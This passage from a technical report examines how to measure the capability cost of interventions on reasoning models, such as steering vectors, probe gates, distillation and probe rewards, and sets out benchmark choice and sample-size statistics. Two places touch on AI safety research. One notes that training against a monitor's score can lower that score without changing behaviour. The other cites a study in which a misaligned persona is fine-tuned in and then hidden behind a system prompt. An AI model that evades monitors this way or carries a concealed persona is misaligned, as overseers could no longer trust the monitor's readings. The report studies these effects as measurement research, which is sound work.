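| Redundant checks per solution | 7.6 | 2.9 |

Random skipping is the right control because leaving out a quarter of the edits weakens any intervention, so a gate may keep more accuracy than full steering only because it makes fewer edits. Matching the number and grouping of the gate's skipped breaks isolates the effect of the probe's choices. In this test, those choices had no visible benefit. The 95% interval for the accuracy difference runs from 2.7 points worse to 0.6 points better than random skipping, so any benefit was small.

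The gate preserved twice as many useful checks, but accuracy didn't improve, possibly because the model often reaches the right answer even without such a check, as Vitenko's count of repairs suggested. Predicting that a check will help is therefore different from predicting that steering will do harm. The extra checks may also have helped too few solutions for a test of this size to detect.

The gate's low token savings are easier to explain. Each firing let the model continue a run of doubt, most of which was redundant. The monitor also ran on text that steering had already changed, where it fired at 12.1% of eligible breaks, compared with 10% on the unsteered text Vitenko used to set the threshold.

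Vitenko also tried to make the vector selective by building it only from redundant checks. This vector was almost identical to one built from useful checks, with a cosine similarity of 0.98–0.99. On another 400 hard problems, the redundant-check vector lowered accuracy by 3.7 points, compared with 3.3 for the original vector. This method therefore didn't yield separate directions for the two kinds of check that steering could target.

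The same control would help with safety gates. Herbster and colleagues compared StTP and StMP against a vector applied to every token. A control that edited the same share of tokens, chosen at random, by similar amounts would show how much the boundary contributes beyond reducing the number of edits.

### Training on steered solutions

A developer can avoid gates by training the model to behave as if it were being steered. Vitenko steered Qwen3-8B while it solved 6,268 MATH training problems, kept the shortest correct steered solution to each, and fine-tuned a copy of the model on them. This distillation produced a model that ran without the steering vector. The training objective didn't include a monitor score, so the experiment doesn't show how much capability a model would lose if a regulariser used one.

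On 1,000 problems spread evenly over the five levels, the student used 33.2% fewer tokens and lost 0.85 points, with an interval from 0.35 to 1.35, which is within Vitenko's two-point margin. On 400 problems from the two hardest levels, it lost 1.44 points, and the interval, from 0.44 to 2.44, extends beyond that margin. The student lost 0.36 points on GSM8K and 4.46 on contest problems from AIME and AMC, so its loss also rose with difficulty across these datasets.

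Much of that loss may come from fine-tuning itself. Vitenko trained a second student on the model's shortest correct solutions written without steering. This student's reasoning stayed about as long as before, yet it lost 0.52 points on the mixed problems and 0.88 on the hard ones, about 60% of the first student's losses. The first student scored only 0.32 and 0.56 points below the second, and both intervals were within the margin.

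The full loss of 1.44 points is the relevant figure for deciding whether to replace the original model, and the 0.56-point difference is the relevant one for judging what the steered text contributed. Neither comparison separates the effect of steering from the effect of choosing the shortest solutions, which may contain fewer of the checks that hard problems need.

The steered 8B model that wrote the training solutions lost only 0.02 and 0.31 points on the same two sets, and both intervals include zero. The comparison with the student is indirect because the steered model ran on different software, and Vitenko measured its loss against an unsteered model on that software. Still, a small loss while a vector is active doesn't guarantee an equally small loss after training on the steered model's output.

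Vitenko also applied a kind of gate to the training data for a student based on Qwen3-1.7B, using unsteered solutions wherever steering had lost a correct answer. The two versions of this student lost 1.5 and 1.6 points, and both intervals extended past a loss of two points. The ungated 1.7B students lost 2.3 to 3.6 points, but on other problem sets, so the benefit of the gate is uncertain.

### Rewarding a probe's score

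*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) is the closest of these experiments to monitor-based training. It trained Gemma-3-12B to correct its own false statements, using probes as both a gate and a source of reward. One set of probes flagged claims that were probably false. The model then chose whether to maintain, retract or correct each flagged claim, and another probe scored the retraction or correction. Training reinforced responses with high scores, provided they were also readable and specific.

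The system made 58% fewer false claims than the original model when the probes kept running after training and it used the best of 32 proposed corrections each time. Without the probes, the trained model made only 10% fewer false claims than the original.

False alarms became more harmful after training. When the monitor wrongly flagged a true claim, the original model left it intact in 29–44% of cases, but the trained model almost never did, which makes sense because the reward for maintaining a claim was zero whether or not the claim was true. The monitor wrongly flagged about 0.9 true claims per answer, and the system corrected or retracted about 3.1 false ones. That is a good tradeoff for long factual answers with about 60 claims, but in a mathematical proof, retracting one correct step could spoil the result.

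Prasad and colleagues also report that inserting repeated or severe corrections into the text occasionally made the rest of the answer degenerate. A long chain of thought would give the monitor more opportunities to cause this.

The paper concludes that the trained model performs much like the original on standard benchmarks. The table compares five of the ten scores with the results that the model's developer reports.

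| Benchmark | Original, as reported by its developer | Original, as measured | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 71.9 | 69.2 | 67.2 |
| GSM8K | 94.4 | 72.3 | 73.0 |
| MATH | 83.8 | 23.3 | 23.0 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 85.7 | 55.4 | 55.2 |
| GPQA | – | 26.3 | 27.3 |

The two-point loss on MMLU is probably real. If the evaluation used the whole test and 10% of the answers changed between right and wrong, the confidence interval would be about ±0.5 points. The small change on MATH is much less informative than it looks. The original model scored 60 points below its published result, which suggests a problem with the prompt, the length limit or the parser. If the test credited only a random 28% of the problems the model could solve, a true loss of five points would appear as 1.4. On GPQA, a score of 26.3% is close to guessing and leaves almost no room for a loss.

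The benchmarks appear to have tested the trained model without the probes. If so, the small score changes apply only to the model with the 10% reduction in false claims, and the capability cost of the full system, which had a 58% reduction, is unknown.

This method also differs from the regulariser defined at the start, which adds $\lambda\,m(h)$ to the training loss. Prasad and colleagues ran the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model, so the trained model could raise its reward only by writing different text. With a regulariser, training can also lower the monitor's score by moving the activations away from what the monitor detects, without changing the behaviour. Such a model might lose no capability because its behaviour had barely changed. A matched-effect comparison therefore needs a measure of behaviour that is separate from the monitor's score. None of the training experiments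 described here applies a regulariser of this kind and then tests long reasoning.

### The safety tax on reasoning models

Ordinary safety training can badly damage long reasoning, even without a monitor. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned 32-billion-parameter reasoning models on 1,000 harmful requests paired with safe responses. They used two datasets. SafeChain included long reasoning before each response, while DirectRefusal always used the same one-sentence thought, "I should not answer this question!", followed by a refusal. The table shows the results for the model s1.1-32B.

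| Model | Harmful answers | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.7% | 16.7% | 40.4% | 65.2% |
| Reasoning model | 60.4% | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% |
| After SafeChain | 30.8% | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% |
| After DirectRefusal | 0.8% | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% |

After training on DirectRefusal, the model scored lower on all three tests than it had before it learned to reason at length. The dataset's one-sentence thoughts may have taught it to stop thinking early on every kind of question, though Huang and colleagues don't report reasoning lengths on the benchmarks. SafeChain lowered scores much less, but it also prevented fewer harmful answers, so we can't tell from these scores which dataset would preserve more capability if both prevented the same number of harmful answers.

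SafeChain's effects varied between models. It lowered the GPQA score of a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 by one point, or two questions out of 198. It lowered LIMO-32B's score by eight points and slightly increased that model's rate of harmful answers.

Later papers describe ways to reduce the tax. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes one earlier method that freezes the parameters most important for reasoning during safety training. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines the tax as the drop in reasoning performance from the model before safety training, and as zero if performance rises. This definition works for a single precise measurement, but averaging it over noisy measurements overstates the tax. If training has no true effect and the measured change has a standard error of two points, the average tax would be about 0.8 points, because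 losses count and gains are set to zero. Averaging the signed changes avoids this bias.

### Comparing models that have no off switch

Setting a steering vector's strength to zero recovers exactly the original model. When a change is trained in, however, the $\lambda = 0$ baseline is a separately trained model, and each further value of $\lambda$ requires another training run. Some methods, including the one used for Vitenko's 8B students, put the changes in a small set of added weights. A developer can remove these weights to recover the original model, but the $\lambda = 0$ baseline still has to be trained separately.

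Preventative steering has this problem even though it uses a vector. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) describes the developer adding a vector for an unwanted trait at every token during fine-tuning, then removing it at deployment. Supplying the trait through the vector is meant to reduce how much training builds it into the weights. The vector is gone when the model is tested, but its influence on the weights remains, so the right comparison is a model fine-tuned on the same data without the vector.

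The training texts may also be much shorter than the reasoning this report covers. *Shifting the Gradient* (2026) compares preventative steering with a prompt-based method, and limits training texts to 512 tokens. A capability test on texts of that length would provide little evidence of how such training affects a 15,000-token answer.

Two training runs that differ only in their random seed, which sets details such as the order of the data, can produce models of different ability. Let $\sigma_T$ be the standard deviation of true accuracy between such runs. With $r$ runs of each kind, training randomness alone gives the measured difference a standard error of

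$$\sigma_T\sqrt{2/r}$$

If $\sigma_T$ is one point, a comparison of one penalised model with one baseline has an interval of about ±2.8 points, however many questions the developer uses. Five runs of each reduce it to about ±1.2 points. The developer can't estimate $\sigma_T$ from only one run of each. Vitenko trained each student once, so the intervals above describe those particular students. Intervals for the method in general would probably be wider.

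*Conditional misalignment* (2026) shows that whether training has its intended effect can depend on the seed. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 ten times on data that teaches it to adopt Hitler's persona, using a system prompt meant to keep the persona from appearing in ordinary use. This worked in nine runs and failed in one, which they excluded from their later analysis. A study of capability cost should keep such runs, because a developer who trains a model only once may get one that fails.

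A developer needs only one training run to show that a finished model is good enough to release, provided they test it on enough questions. To show that the training method preserves capability, they have to repeat the training with different seeds.

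## Choosing long tasks on which a loss would show

Whether an intervention appears to preserve capability can depend entirely on the test. Steering with Vitenko's vector for shorter reasoning kept the loss within a two-point margin on school arithmetic but lowered scores by seven points on competition problems. The larger models' losses almost disappeared on a set of problems they nearly always solved. Before steering a model, a developer can check most of the properties that made these tests give different results.

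### What a test needs

The unmodified model should get a good share of the questions right and a good share wrong. Let $p$ be its accuracy, and suppose an intervention cuts the odds of a right answer by a small fraction $\delta$ on every question. Accuracy then falls by about $\delta\,p(1-p)$, while the noise in an average over $n$ answers is proportional to $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. The number of questions needed to detect the loss therefore grows as

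$$n \propto \frac{1}{\delta^2\,p(1-p)}$$

To detect the same fall in the odds of a correct answer, a test with a baseline of 80% or 20% needs about 1.6 times as many questions as one with a baseline of 50%. A baseline of 95% requires 5.3 times as many, and 99% about 25 times. A baseline between 20% and 80% is therefore a reasonable target. This range also stops a developer from meeting the margin just by picking easy questions, on which the same fall in the odds lowers the score by fewer points.

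Anyone who filters questions to reach a suitable baseline should measure the baseline again on the filtered set. Vitenko selected 997 GSM8K questions that the 1.7B model had solved in all four earlier attempts, and the model scored 98.92% on new attempts. If Vitenko had reused the earlier attempts as the baseline, the vector's loss of 0.78 points would have looked like 1.86 points. For questions the model had failed, reusing the earlier attempts would instead hide part of the loss.

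A program should be able to check the model's answers, and the answer key needs checking too. Vitenko rewrote eight reference answers in MATH-500 that used a shorthand for fractions. If a grader misreads a reference answer, it can mark the model wrong both with and without the intervention, so that question can't show a loss.

The unmodified model should also write long outputs on the task, but a task that produces long outputs can still be too easy to show a loss. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) gave GPT-5.2 three simple problems in sizes from 5 to 101, including a majority count and a search for a path through a network. The number of reasoning tokens grew roughly in proportion to the size, but accuracy stayed near 100% at every reasoning level. On such a task, a steering vector could impair the model's reasoning considerably before accuracy fell.

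The questions should be new to the model. A model trained on a problem and its answer may reproduce the answer even when it reasons badly. This would raise the score and probably make the capability loss look smaller than it is.

### Four kinds of long task

Competition mathematics is the most direct test of long reasoning. In synthetic tasks, such as the running-sum task of Sinha and colleagues, a program generates the questions and sets the number of steps. Long-context tests, such as LongBench v2 (described in *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning*, 2026), put a lot of text in the prompt. Agent tasks have the model use tools over many turns. In Terminal-Bench, an agent works at a command line on jobs such as compiling code or configuring a system, and a test suite checks the result (*On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities*, 2026). *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) has agents do office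 and creative work on a desktop computer.

| Family | Example | Tasks | Typical length | Main fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | AIME, 2022 to 2025 | 120 | Over 10,000 tokens written | Few problems, all public |
| Synthetic | Running sum | Unlimited | Set by the developer | May not reflect real work |
| Long context | LongBench v2 | 503 | 8,000 to 2 million words read | Answers can be short |
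| Agents | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 89 | Many commands | Scores depend on the surrounding software |
| Agents | OSWorld 2.0 | 108 | About 318 tool calls | Most models complete few tasks |

Competition problems suit mid-sized open models best. On Vitenko's mix of 128 problems, the unmodified 1.7B model scored 50.0%, but the 235B model already scored 83.4%. Testing the strongest models requires harder problems, such as the research-level ones on which 2026 frontier models wrote 22,000 to 80,000 tokens. Problems from the newest contest are the least likely to have been in the training data, but one year of AIME has only 30 problems.

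### Adding steps without making them harder

Harder contest problems take longer to solve, so a larger loss on them could come from either difficulty or length. A synthetic task such as the running sum can separate the two, because every step is the same kind of lookup and addition. Going from 10 steps to 1,000 makes the task longer without making any step harder.

Let $p_t$ and $q_t$ be the unmodified and modified models' accuracies at step $t$, leaving out mistakes carried over from earlier steps. The cost at that step is

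$$c_t = p_t - q_t$$

If $c_t$ stays constant, the intervention does the same harm at every step, and the loss is greater on long tasks only because they have more steps. If $c_t$ rises with $t$, the damage is accumulating. A developer could test the effect of difficulty instead by keeping the number of steps fixed and using larger numbers.

The same task can give a single figure for how far a model gets. Sinha and colleagues searched for the longest list that each model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time, and found that GPT-5 could manage more than 2,100 steps. The new questions are computer-generated, so the model can't have memorised them. But Sinha and colleagues note that good performance on this task is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks. A model could, in principle, add the numbers in parallel, so the task doesn't force it to reason step by step.

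Chained problems force the model to use earlier answers in later problems. *h1* (2025) inserts a function of one GSM8K answer into the next problem and recomputes that problem's correct answer. *R-Horizon* (2025) also links mathematics problems so that the model has to solve them in order.

In Vitenko's figures, Qwen3-1.7B averaged 1,813 tokens on the 997 easy GSM8K questions, so a chain of three would take about 5,400, close to the model's average of 5,602 on MATH-500. If accuracy on each question were the same in the chain as alone, the steering vector would lower accuracy on the whole chain from 96.8% to 94.5%, a loss of 2.3 points. A much larger loss would suggest that steering does more harm late in a long output. A longer chain can also bring accuracy on an easy task down from near 100%. With 15 questions, the chain would take about 27,000 tokens, the unmodified model's accuracy would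 fall to 85%, and the expected loss from steering would grow to 9.5 points.

ChainSearch, a numbers puzzle from Nwadike and colleagues, can show how a solution fails. After every move, a program can check whether the target is still reachable without backtracking. A developer could therefore count how often a steered model makes a move that rules this out, and how often it undoes such a move. Nwadike and colleagues used a tiny model trained on the puzzle, but a larger model could write its moves in the same format.

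### Long inputs

Long-context tests check whether steering makes a model lose track of information in its prompt. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, in *Don't Lose Focus*, argue that this is a primary cause of the damage steering does to reasoning and retrieval. A steering vector changes the queries that attention layers compute, and therefore how well they match earlier tokens' keys. If the match score for token $i$ changes by $s_i$, its share of attention goes from $w_i$ to

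$$w_i' = \frac{w_i\,e^{s_i}}{\sum_j w_j\,e^{s_j}}$$

Damage from steering could be almost invisible on a short prompt. Suppose the one relevant token starts with 10,000 times the weight of any other token. With 100 other tokens in the context, it receives 99% of the attention, and it still receives 97% if steering lowers its score by 1 and leaves the other scores unchanged. With 10,000 other tokens, the same change reduces its share from 50% to 27%.

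Luo and colleagues' remedy preserves attention to a small set of important tokens. They report that it reduces the performance loss by a factor of five to seven and keeps over 95% of the steering effect.

A long prompt doesn't guarantee a long output. LongBench v2 uses multiple-choice questions, and if the model answers without reasoning, a steering vector that acts only on generated tokens has little chance to do harm. A task that requires both reading and reasoning is a better choice. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) tests models on long word lists containing decoys. With reasoning turned off, GPT-5.4 scored at most 5% on every variant except the easiest.

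The same paper requested up to 128,000 tokens from GPT-5.4, then counted any answer longer than 16,000 tokens as wrong to match the other models' limit. Rescoring one set of outputs this way can give the accuracy at every lower limit. If a steered model loses ten points of accuracy at a 16,000-token limit and none at 128,000, it can still solve the problems but needs more tokens.

### Agent tasks

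Agent tasks come closest to the work people want models to do. The median *OSWorld 2.0* task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. In one task, the agent files an expense claim using receipts, emails and bank records, and a new email changes the task partway through.

However, most agents rarely finish these tasks. The best, Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of them, and completion fell toward zero on the longest ones. *LongHorizon-Harness* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a completion rate of 2.8% for Qwen 3.7-Plus, or 3 of 108 tasks. Even a vector that made this model useless could not lower that rate by more than 2.8 points. Partial credit helps, since each task has about 27 checkpoints and Opus 4.8 earned 54.8% of the available credit. But partial scores stayed high even where completion fell sharply, so a developer needs to report both measures.

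Scores also depend on the harness, the software that gives the model its tools and manages its context. Ma and colleagues changed the harness but not the model, which raised Qwen's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 by 7.5 points, to 77.2%, and roughly tripled its completion rate on OSWorld 2.0. The steered and unsteered models therefore need the same harness. They also need the same benchmark version, because Terminal-Bench 2.1 fixed 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0, according to *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026). Even when the whole setup is the same, that paper reports that scores vary between runs by about one point on two software-repair tests and two points on a third.

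High scores may not carry over to ordinary work either. *TerminalWorld* (2026) argues that the tasks in terminal benchmarks often differ from what developers do day to day.

Running agents is expensive. *PACE* (2026) estimates that running Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks, costs $1.19 per task, or about $600 for one pass. It predicts agent scores from a small selection of ordinary test questions at less than 1% of the cost, with an average error under four points. These predictions are useful for ranking models but too imprecise for a two-point margin. They may also become less accurate if steering affects performance on short questions and agent tasks by different amounts.

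A steered agent might also finish the same tasks but waste more effort, a loss that success rates can miss. Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026) built 191 agent tasks with automatic checkers and a single harness in *Beyond Task Success*, and labeled each tool call as effective, redundant, repeated or an error. Running a model on these tasks with and without steering would show whether steering made it less efficient.

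An arXiv search found no 2026 report from an AI laboratory of long-task scores under an internal intervention, though one may exist elsewhere.

### Steering an agent's use of tools

The nearest evidence comes from much shorter tasks. In *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering*, Chen, Siu and colleagues (2026) tried to stop models from calling tools they didn't need. The model began each turn with a heading such as "Reasoning", "Code" or "Search". They computed a steering vector by subtracting the average activation at tool headings from the average at reasoning headings, and added it only at the marker that opens a heading. They tested this on mathematics questions, questions that need up-to-date information, and vague requests where the model should ask for details.

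The table gives tool calls per question and accuracy, without and with the vector.

| Model | Mathematics: calls | Accuracy | Up-to-date information: calls | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 3.90 → 0.56 | 13.3% → 11.8% | 1.67 → 1.12 | 49% → 39% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.93 → 0.35 | 51.0% → 48.3% | 2.05 → 1.50 | 56% → 45% |
| Mistral-Nemo | 2.35 → 0.52 | 46.0% → 43.5% | 1.19 → 1.20 | 59% → 47% |
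| Mistral-Small | 1.55 → 0.13 | 76.0% → 65.4% | 1.73 → 1.48 | 62% → 49% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 3.53 → 0.82 | 67.5% → 63.2% | 2.08 → 1.90 | 63% → 49% |

Suppressing tools lowered accuracy in mathematics for all five models, by 4.3 points on average and by 10.6 for Mistral-Small. Four of the five losses would exceed a two-point margin. Chen and colleagues nevertheless conclude that suppressing tools is fairly safe in mathematics and harmful in the other two domains, where models need information they don't have.

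Missing searches can't fully explain the losses on up-to-date questions. Mistral-Nemo made as many calls as before, yet its accuracy fell by 12 points. When Chen and colleagues instead removed the vector's direction from the activations, tool use rose, but accuracy on these questions still fell by about 12 points on average. Either the edit does damage or something else differed between the conditions, possibly the prompt. The baseline used a prompt from an earlier paper, whereas the steered models apparently used a new one that required the headings. Running the unsteered models on the new prompt would separate the effect of the prompt from that of the edit.

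With about one to four tool calls per question in the unsteered runs, the study tells us little about a task with 300.

### Time horizon as a measure of cost

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, summarises long-task ability as a time horizon. A model's 50% horizon is the time people need for tasks that the model completes half the time (Zhu and Cai, 2026, *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*). A model with a four-hour 50% horizon succeeds on about half of the tasks that take a person four hours.

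A developer could report how much an intervention shortens the horizon. Suppose the odds of success are inversely proportional to how long a task takes a person. Cutting the odds by 25% would then shorten a four-hour horizon to three hours. Ma and colleagues cite METR's finding that horizons have doubled about every seven months, and recently about every four. At those rates, the intervention would set the model back by 2.9 or 1.7 months of progress. A setback in months is easier to understand than a loss of several points on an unfamiliar benchmark.

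The measure is too noisy to show whether a loss is small enough to accept. With 100 tasks near the horizon and 20% of the outcomes flipping between success and failure, the 95% interval for the difference in success rates would be about ±8.8 percentage points, even if the two rates came out equal. The true horizon could be anywhere from 30% shorter to 43% longer.

A single horizon may also fail to show where the harm occurs, because a vector might damage performance only on the longest tasks. Human time is an imperfect measure of difficulty too, since *OSWorld 2.0* found that tasks that are easy for people are often hard for agents. Zhu and Cai add that METR's tasks are comparatively tidy and that many uses need more than 50% reliability. The horizon is more useful for explaining a loss than as a pass-or-fail test.

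### Compressed models as a check on the test

Compressing a model can show whether a test detects damage. Like steering at every token, compression disturbs the model's computation throughout a long output. *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested compressed reasoning models on five benchmarks with a limit of 32,768 tokens. The table shows how many points a 32-billion-parameter model lost when each of three methods reduced its weights, activations and attention cache to 4 bits. LiveCodeBench is a programming test.

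| | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME (120 problems) | GPQA | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed accuracy | 94.4% | 96.4% | 61.7% | 65.2% | 54.9% |
| Loss with FlatQuant | 0.0 | 1.4 | 4.2 | 6.1 | 0.0 |
| Loss with QuaRot | 0.5 | 2.2 | 10.8 | 4.5 | 6.0 |
| Loss with MXFP4 | 1.1 | 3.2 | 25.8 | 9.6 | 21.3 |

Liu and colleagues use the FlatQuant results to argue that accuracy falls more on harder mathematics. That example is weak, because 4.2 points on AIME is five problems out of 120. The MXFP4 results are much stronger evidence. The model solved 31 fewer AIME problems, but testing only on GSM8K would have shown a drop of about one point.

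The ceiling explains only part of this. MXFP4 cut the odds of a correct answer by 17% on GSM8K, 49% on MATH-500 and 65% on AIME, so the loss was greater on harder mathematics even after allowing for the high scores. But a benchmark's difficulty depends on the model. The 4-bit Mistral that Bhandari and Wade tested lost 18 points on GSM8K, from a starting score of 54.5%.

The losses don't seem to come from shorter reasoning. Mild compression left output length almost unchanged, and more aggressive compression tended to increase it, especially in small models. So a model can lose accuracy on hard problems without doing less checking, and a vector that doesn't change reasoning length could still reduce accuracy on those problems.

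Before testing a steering vector, a developer can run the proposed test on a compressed copy of the model that is known to be somewhat worse. If the test can't distinguish the copy from the original, a good score for the steered model means little. The copy should be only slightly damaged, because almost any test on hard problems would detect a loss of 26 points.

### Grouping results by output length

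Once the results are in, it's tempting to sort them by output length and compare accuracy within each group. This can create a loss that doesn't exist. Suppose an intervention shortens 20 outputs out of 100 but changes none of the answers:

| | Outputs under 4,000 tokens | Outputs over 4,000 tokens | All outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 57 of 60 correct (95%) | 20 of 40 correct (50%) | 77% |
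| Modified | 71 of 80 correct (89%) | 6 of 20 correct (30%) | 77% |

Accuracy falls by 6 points in the short group and 20 in the long one, although every answer is the same as before. Of the 20 outputs that moved from the long group to the short one, 14 were correct. That rate was above the long group's average and below the short group's, so the move lowered both. If different problems had moved, the regrouping could have hidden a real loss. Vitenko's vector shortened outputs by 31% on MATH-500 and 46% on GSM8K, enough to move many answers across any such boundary.

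The groups should depend on something the intervention can't change. For mathematics, that could be the difficulty level or the number of problems in a chain. *Adaptive Consistency Graph for Long-Horizon Agents* (Wang, Peng and Wang, 2026) groups software repairs by how many separate places in the code need changing. With the paper's method, a DeepSeek model fixed 71.6% of the bugs that needed one change and 48.6% of those that needed three.

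To study the effect of length itself, a developer can group the problems by how much the unmodified model usually writes on them. This requires separate runs for grouping and for the baseline. Failed attempts tend to be longer, so if the same runs were used for both, the long group would contain many problems where the unmodified model happened to fail. The modified model would attempt those problems afresh and could score higher on them without being any better.

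## Sample sizes, margins and what to report

A test on well-chosen tasks can still be too small to support any claim. With Vitenko's 128 competition problems, even a measured loss of zero might not have shown that the true loss was within the two-point margin. A developer can calculate in advance how many questions a test needs.

### The sample-size formula

With one attempt at each of $n$ questions, a flip rate of $f$ and a small true loss $C$, the standard error of the measured loss is about $\sqrt{f/n}$. The claim passes if the measured loss plus 1.96 standard errors is below the margin $M$. The measured loss also varies by chance, so for an 80% chance of passing, the gap between $C$ and $M$ has to be another 0.84 standard errors wide:

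$$M - C = (1.96 + 0.84)\sqrt{f/n} \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2 f}{(M-C)^2}$$

If 11% of questions flip, as in the earlier 1,000-question example, and there is no true loss, then $n$ is about 2,160 for a two-point margin. With 1,000 questions, a harmless intervention would fail slightly more than half the time. The table gives the number of questions needed when there is no true loss.

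| Flip rate | 1-point margin | 2-point margin | 3-point margin | 5-point margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3,920 | 980 | 440 | 160 |
| 11% | 8,620 | 2,160 | 960 | 340 |
| 25% | 19,600 | 4,900 | 2,180 | 780 |

Showing that an intervention's loss is within the margin takes many more questions when the intervention has a small true loss than when it has none. With an 11% flip rate and a two-point margin, a true loss of half a point requires 3,830 questions, and a true loss of one point requires 8,620.

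Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, derives essentially the same formula for detecting a difference between two models. In the paper's example, detecting a three-point difference takes about 969 questions, so Miller suggests that new tests have at least 1,000. But the example assumes no randomness in the answers, as when a grader reads the answer probabilities directly. With the sampling noise Miller assumes elsewhere in the paper, detecting the same difference takes about 3,880 questions.

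The flip rate is unknown before the test but can be guessed from accuracy. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, on many tests, the variance of the paired difference is close to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is accuracy. That gives a flip rate of about 11% at 87% accuracy and 25% at 50%.

A steered model should resemble its original more closely than two separate models would, but sampling alone causes many flips. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (Kaplan, 2026), two runs of the unmodified Qwen2.5-7B disagreed on nine of 40 hard problems, while a version compressed to 4 bits disagreed with the first run on only five. So 2,160 questions with one attempt each are probably too few when the problems are hard.

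### What a 30-question contest can resolve

At a flip rate of 25%, the 95% interval for the loss on one year of AIME is about ±18 points. The margin would have to be about 26 points for a harmless intervention to have an 80% chance of passing. A two-point margin is smaller than the 3.3 points that a single problem is worth.

Even if none of the 30 answers changed, an exact calculation shows that the intervention could still spoil up to 9.5% of such problems, at 95% confidence. The formula would wrongly give an interval of zero width.

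Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, measured how much scores vary when only the random seed changes. They ran each of nine models, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, 20 times and found standard deviations of 5 to 15 points, with the largest on AIME and another small contest. Gains of 10–15% on mathematics tests had been reported for one reinforcement-learning method, but they found no significant improvement when they averaged over several seeds.

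"A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning" recommends at least ten seeds for small tests. A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored 52.3% on AIME 2024, with a standard deviation of 6.3 points between seeds. Running two such models with ten seeds each gives a 95% interval of about ±5.5 points for the difference between their scores. A two-point margin would need about 156 attempts at each of the 30 problems, or 4,680 outputs per model.

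Even then, the result would apply only to those 30 problems. Wang criticises error bars based on repeated runs because they leave out the noise from the choice of questions. If the developer instead tried about 4,700 different problems of similar difficulty once each, the number of outputs would be about the same, and so would the precision if the intervention were harmless. But the result would apply to problems of that kind in general.

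### More attempts at the same questions

New questions are often hard to find, so repeated attempts are still useful. With $k$ attempts at each question, the flip rate in the sample-size formula becomes $\sigma_Q^2 + \sigma_S^2/k$, where $\sigma_Q^2$ is the between-question variance and $\sigma_S^2$ is the sampling variance, both defined earlier. The table uses $\sigma_Q^2 = 0.02$ and $\sigma_S^2 = 0.22$, with no true loss and a two-point margin.

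| Attempts per question | Questions needed | Outputs per model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,700 | 4,700 |
| 4 | 1,470 | 5,880 |
| 8 | 930 | 7,450 |
| 16 | 660 | 10,580 |
| No limit | 390 | – |

Repeating each question reduces the number of distinct questions a developer needs but increases the total number of outputs. One attempt per question is the most efficient design when new questions are plentiful, but when they are scarce, four to eight attempts per question achieve most of the reduction that repetition can provide.

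Miller and Wang differ on how much repetition helps. In Miller's example of two fairly different models and 198 questions, going from one attempt per question to ten lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. Unlimited attempts would lower it only to about 6.6. Wang found that in paired comparisons, sampling noise is usually larger than the noise from the choice of questions. On MATH-500, it was typically more than twice as large, measured as standard errors. Wang's result is probably the better guide here, because the same questions tend to be hard for a model and its steered version.

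Vitenko's intervals give a more direct estimate of the sample size needed. With four attempts per question, the width of the MATH-500 interval implies that about 465 questions would have been enough to show that a harmless vector stays within the margin. The test was therefore large enough, and the vector missed the margin because it reduced accuracy. For the level 5 problems alone, the same calculation gives about 1,050 questions, but the test had only 134.

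The formulas also assume that the questions are independent, but chained problems that share a link are related, as are translations or paraphrases of one question. On one reading test with several questions per passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the naive one. Resampling whole groups of related questions corrects for this, and libraries such as *evalci* (2026) have routines for it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40–60% too small. If a standard error is half its true size, the test needs four times as many questions as the developer thinks.

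### Setting the margin

The margin is a judgement about how much loss is acceptable, which can't be calculated statistically. Vitenko used two points, and Bhandari and Wade used three. Kaplan scored answers from 1 to 7 and chose a margin of 0.3 points as the smallest difference of practical interest.

One way to choose a margin is to count the extra failures it would allow. With a two-percentage-point margin, a company that runs 10,000 tasks a day could see up to 200 more failures a day, and it can weigh those failures against the harm the intervention prevents. Another way is to accept no more capability loss than a prompt with the same effect would cause.

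A two-point loss also matters far more at 99% accuracy, where it triples the number of errors, than at 50%. The developer can keep the margin equally strict at every baseline by setting it as a fall in the odds of a correct answer and converting that to points. The table does this for a 10% fall in the odds, using Wang's rule for the flip rate and one attempt per question.

| Unmodified accuracy | Margin for a 10% fall in odds | Questions needed | Questions needed for a fixed 2-point margin |
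|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.6 points | 2,830 | 4,900 |
| 80% | 1.7 points | 4,150 | 3,140 |
| 95% | 0.5 points | 13,500 | 930 |

Easy questions require the smallest sample to pass under the fixed margin but by far the largest under the odds margin, so the odds margin removes the incentive to pick them.

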